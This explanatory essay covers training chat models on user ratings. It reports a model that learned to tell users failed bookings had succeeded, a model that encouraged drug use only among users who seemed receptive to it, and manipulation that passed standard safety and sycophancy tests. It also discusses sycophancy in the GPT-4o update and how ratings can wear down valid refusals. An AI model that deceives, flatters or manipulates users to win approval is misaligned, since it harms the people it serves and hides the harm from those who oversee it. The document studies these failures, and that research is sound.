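OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward an answer for agreeing with them, the agreement will look like an improvement in any test that relies on their approval. Han and colleagues had a similar problem because they used hearts both to train their model and to measure its success, although they also checked helpfulness and safety.

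### Learning to manipulate users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study what happens when this kind of training continues. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The model almost always behaved well at first, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

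In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to discourage the user from travelling.

Users here gave low ratings to accurate reports of failure because they disliked hearing about it, so honest answers became negative examples. With Kongsilp's simulated shoppers, failed attempts became positive examples because the shoppers were polite about them.

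In another setting, users told the assistant about a temptation such as drug use. Some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in, while others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at a random sample of conversations could therefore easily have missed the change.

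The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

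Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for how users responded, and they admit that some of those rules were unrealistic. For example, the descriptions of gullible users hinted at their gullibility. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The research predates GPT-4o's sycophantic update by several months.

### How much did the low ratings contribute?

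The products and experiments used negative feedback in very different ways:

| Source | What counted as bad | How the developers used it | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Regenerated replies, the end of a conversation or few stars | To choose among four replies | The company, on its users |
| Pang and colleagues | No reply, a short reply or one without joy | To choose among 20 replies | Researchers from Meta and New York University, with crowdworkers and an AI judge |
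| Han and colleagues | Every reply without a heart | In a reward model for training | The company, on its users |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Thumbs-down, among other signals | Tried in a classifier, then left out | The company, on its users |
| Jackson and colleagues | Code suggestions that users didn't accept | As a direct penalty | The company, on its users |
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down | In a reward, together with thumbs-up | The company, on its users |
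| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-down | In KTO, together with thumbs-up | The researchers, in simulations |

None of these sources compares a product trained with low ratings to the same product trained without them. Chai comes closest, because its researchers varied which star ratings counted as bad, but they only filtered replies. Cursor penalises rejected suggestions directly, but its results don't show how the model would have done if it had only been rewarded for accepted ones.

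Positive feedback caused some of the harm. The goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment came from messages that users loved. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early tests with a version of Expert Iteration, a method that normally trains a model to imitate only its most successful answers. These results suggest that discarding every thumbs-down wouldn't prevent manipulation, since a model can learn to lie about a booking when users praise the lie.

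There is also little evidence that low ratings improved chat products much. When Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on public feedback, adding the bad messages to the good ones hardly changed its reward-model score. The case for a direct penalty is strongest in code completion, where each decision is recent and the model has the option of doing nothing.

By 2026, Meta's character team was leaving thumbs-down ratings out of its training, while Cursor was adding failed tool calls to its negative examples. These two companies have given the most detailed accounts of this kind of training.

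### Correct answers that users dislike

Most users liked both answers about rice, but the false, reassuring one had 85% approval and the right one had 60%. Training methods that compare an answer's approval with the average can still make the right answer less likely. If the average were 80%, for example, training would lower the probability of the right answer and raise that of the false one.

The developer needs a source other than user ratings to tell whether the answer was true. Filtering out trolls wouldn't help because these users are honest, and collecting more ratings would only measure the 60% and the 85% more precisely.

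Valid refusals are even more likely to get low ratings, because users seldom like being denied what they asked for. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. They tried to filter out the training examples that caused this with a small safety classifier, but it helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Hearts and safety were negatively correlated, and the safety score fell in both versions of the model trained on hearts.

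Training a model against a correct refusal can do more damage than training it against an answer with a wrong number, because much of the probability the refusal loses can shift to answers that comply, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If an assistant rightly declines to write a fake doctor's note and the user clicks thumbs-down, training on that rating could make the assistant more likely to write the note.
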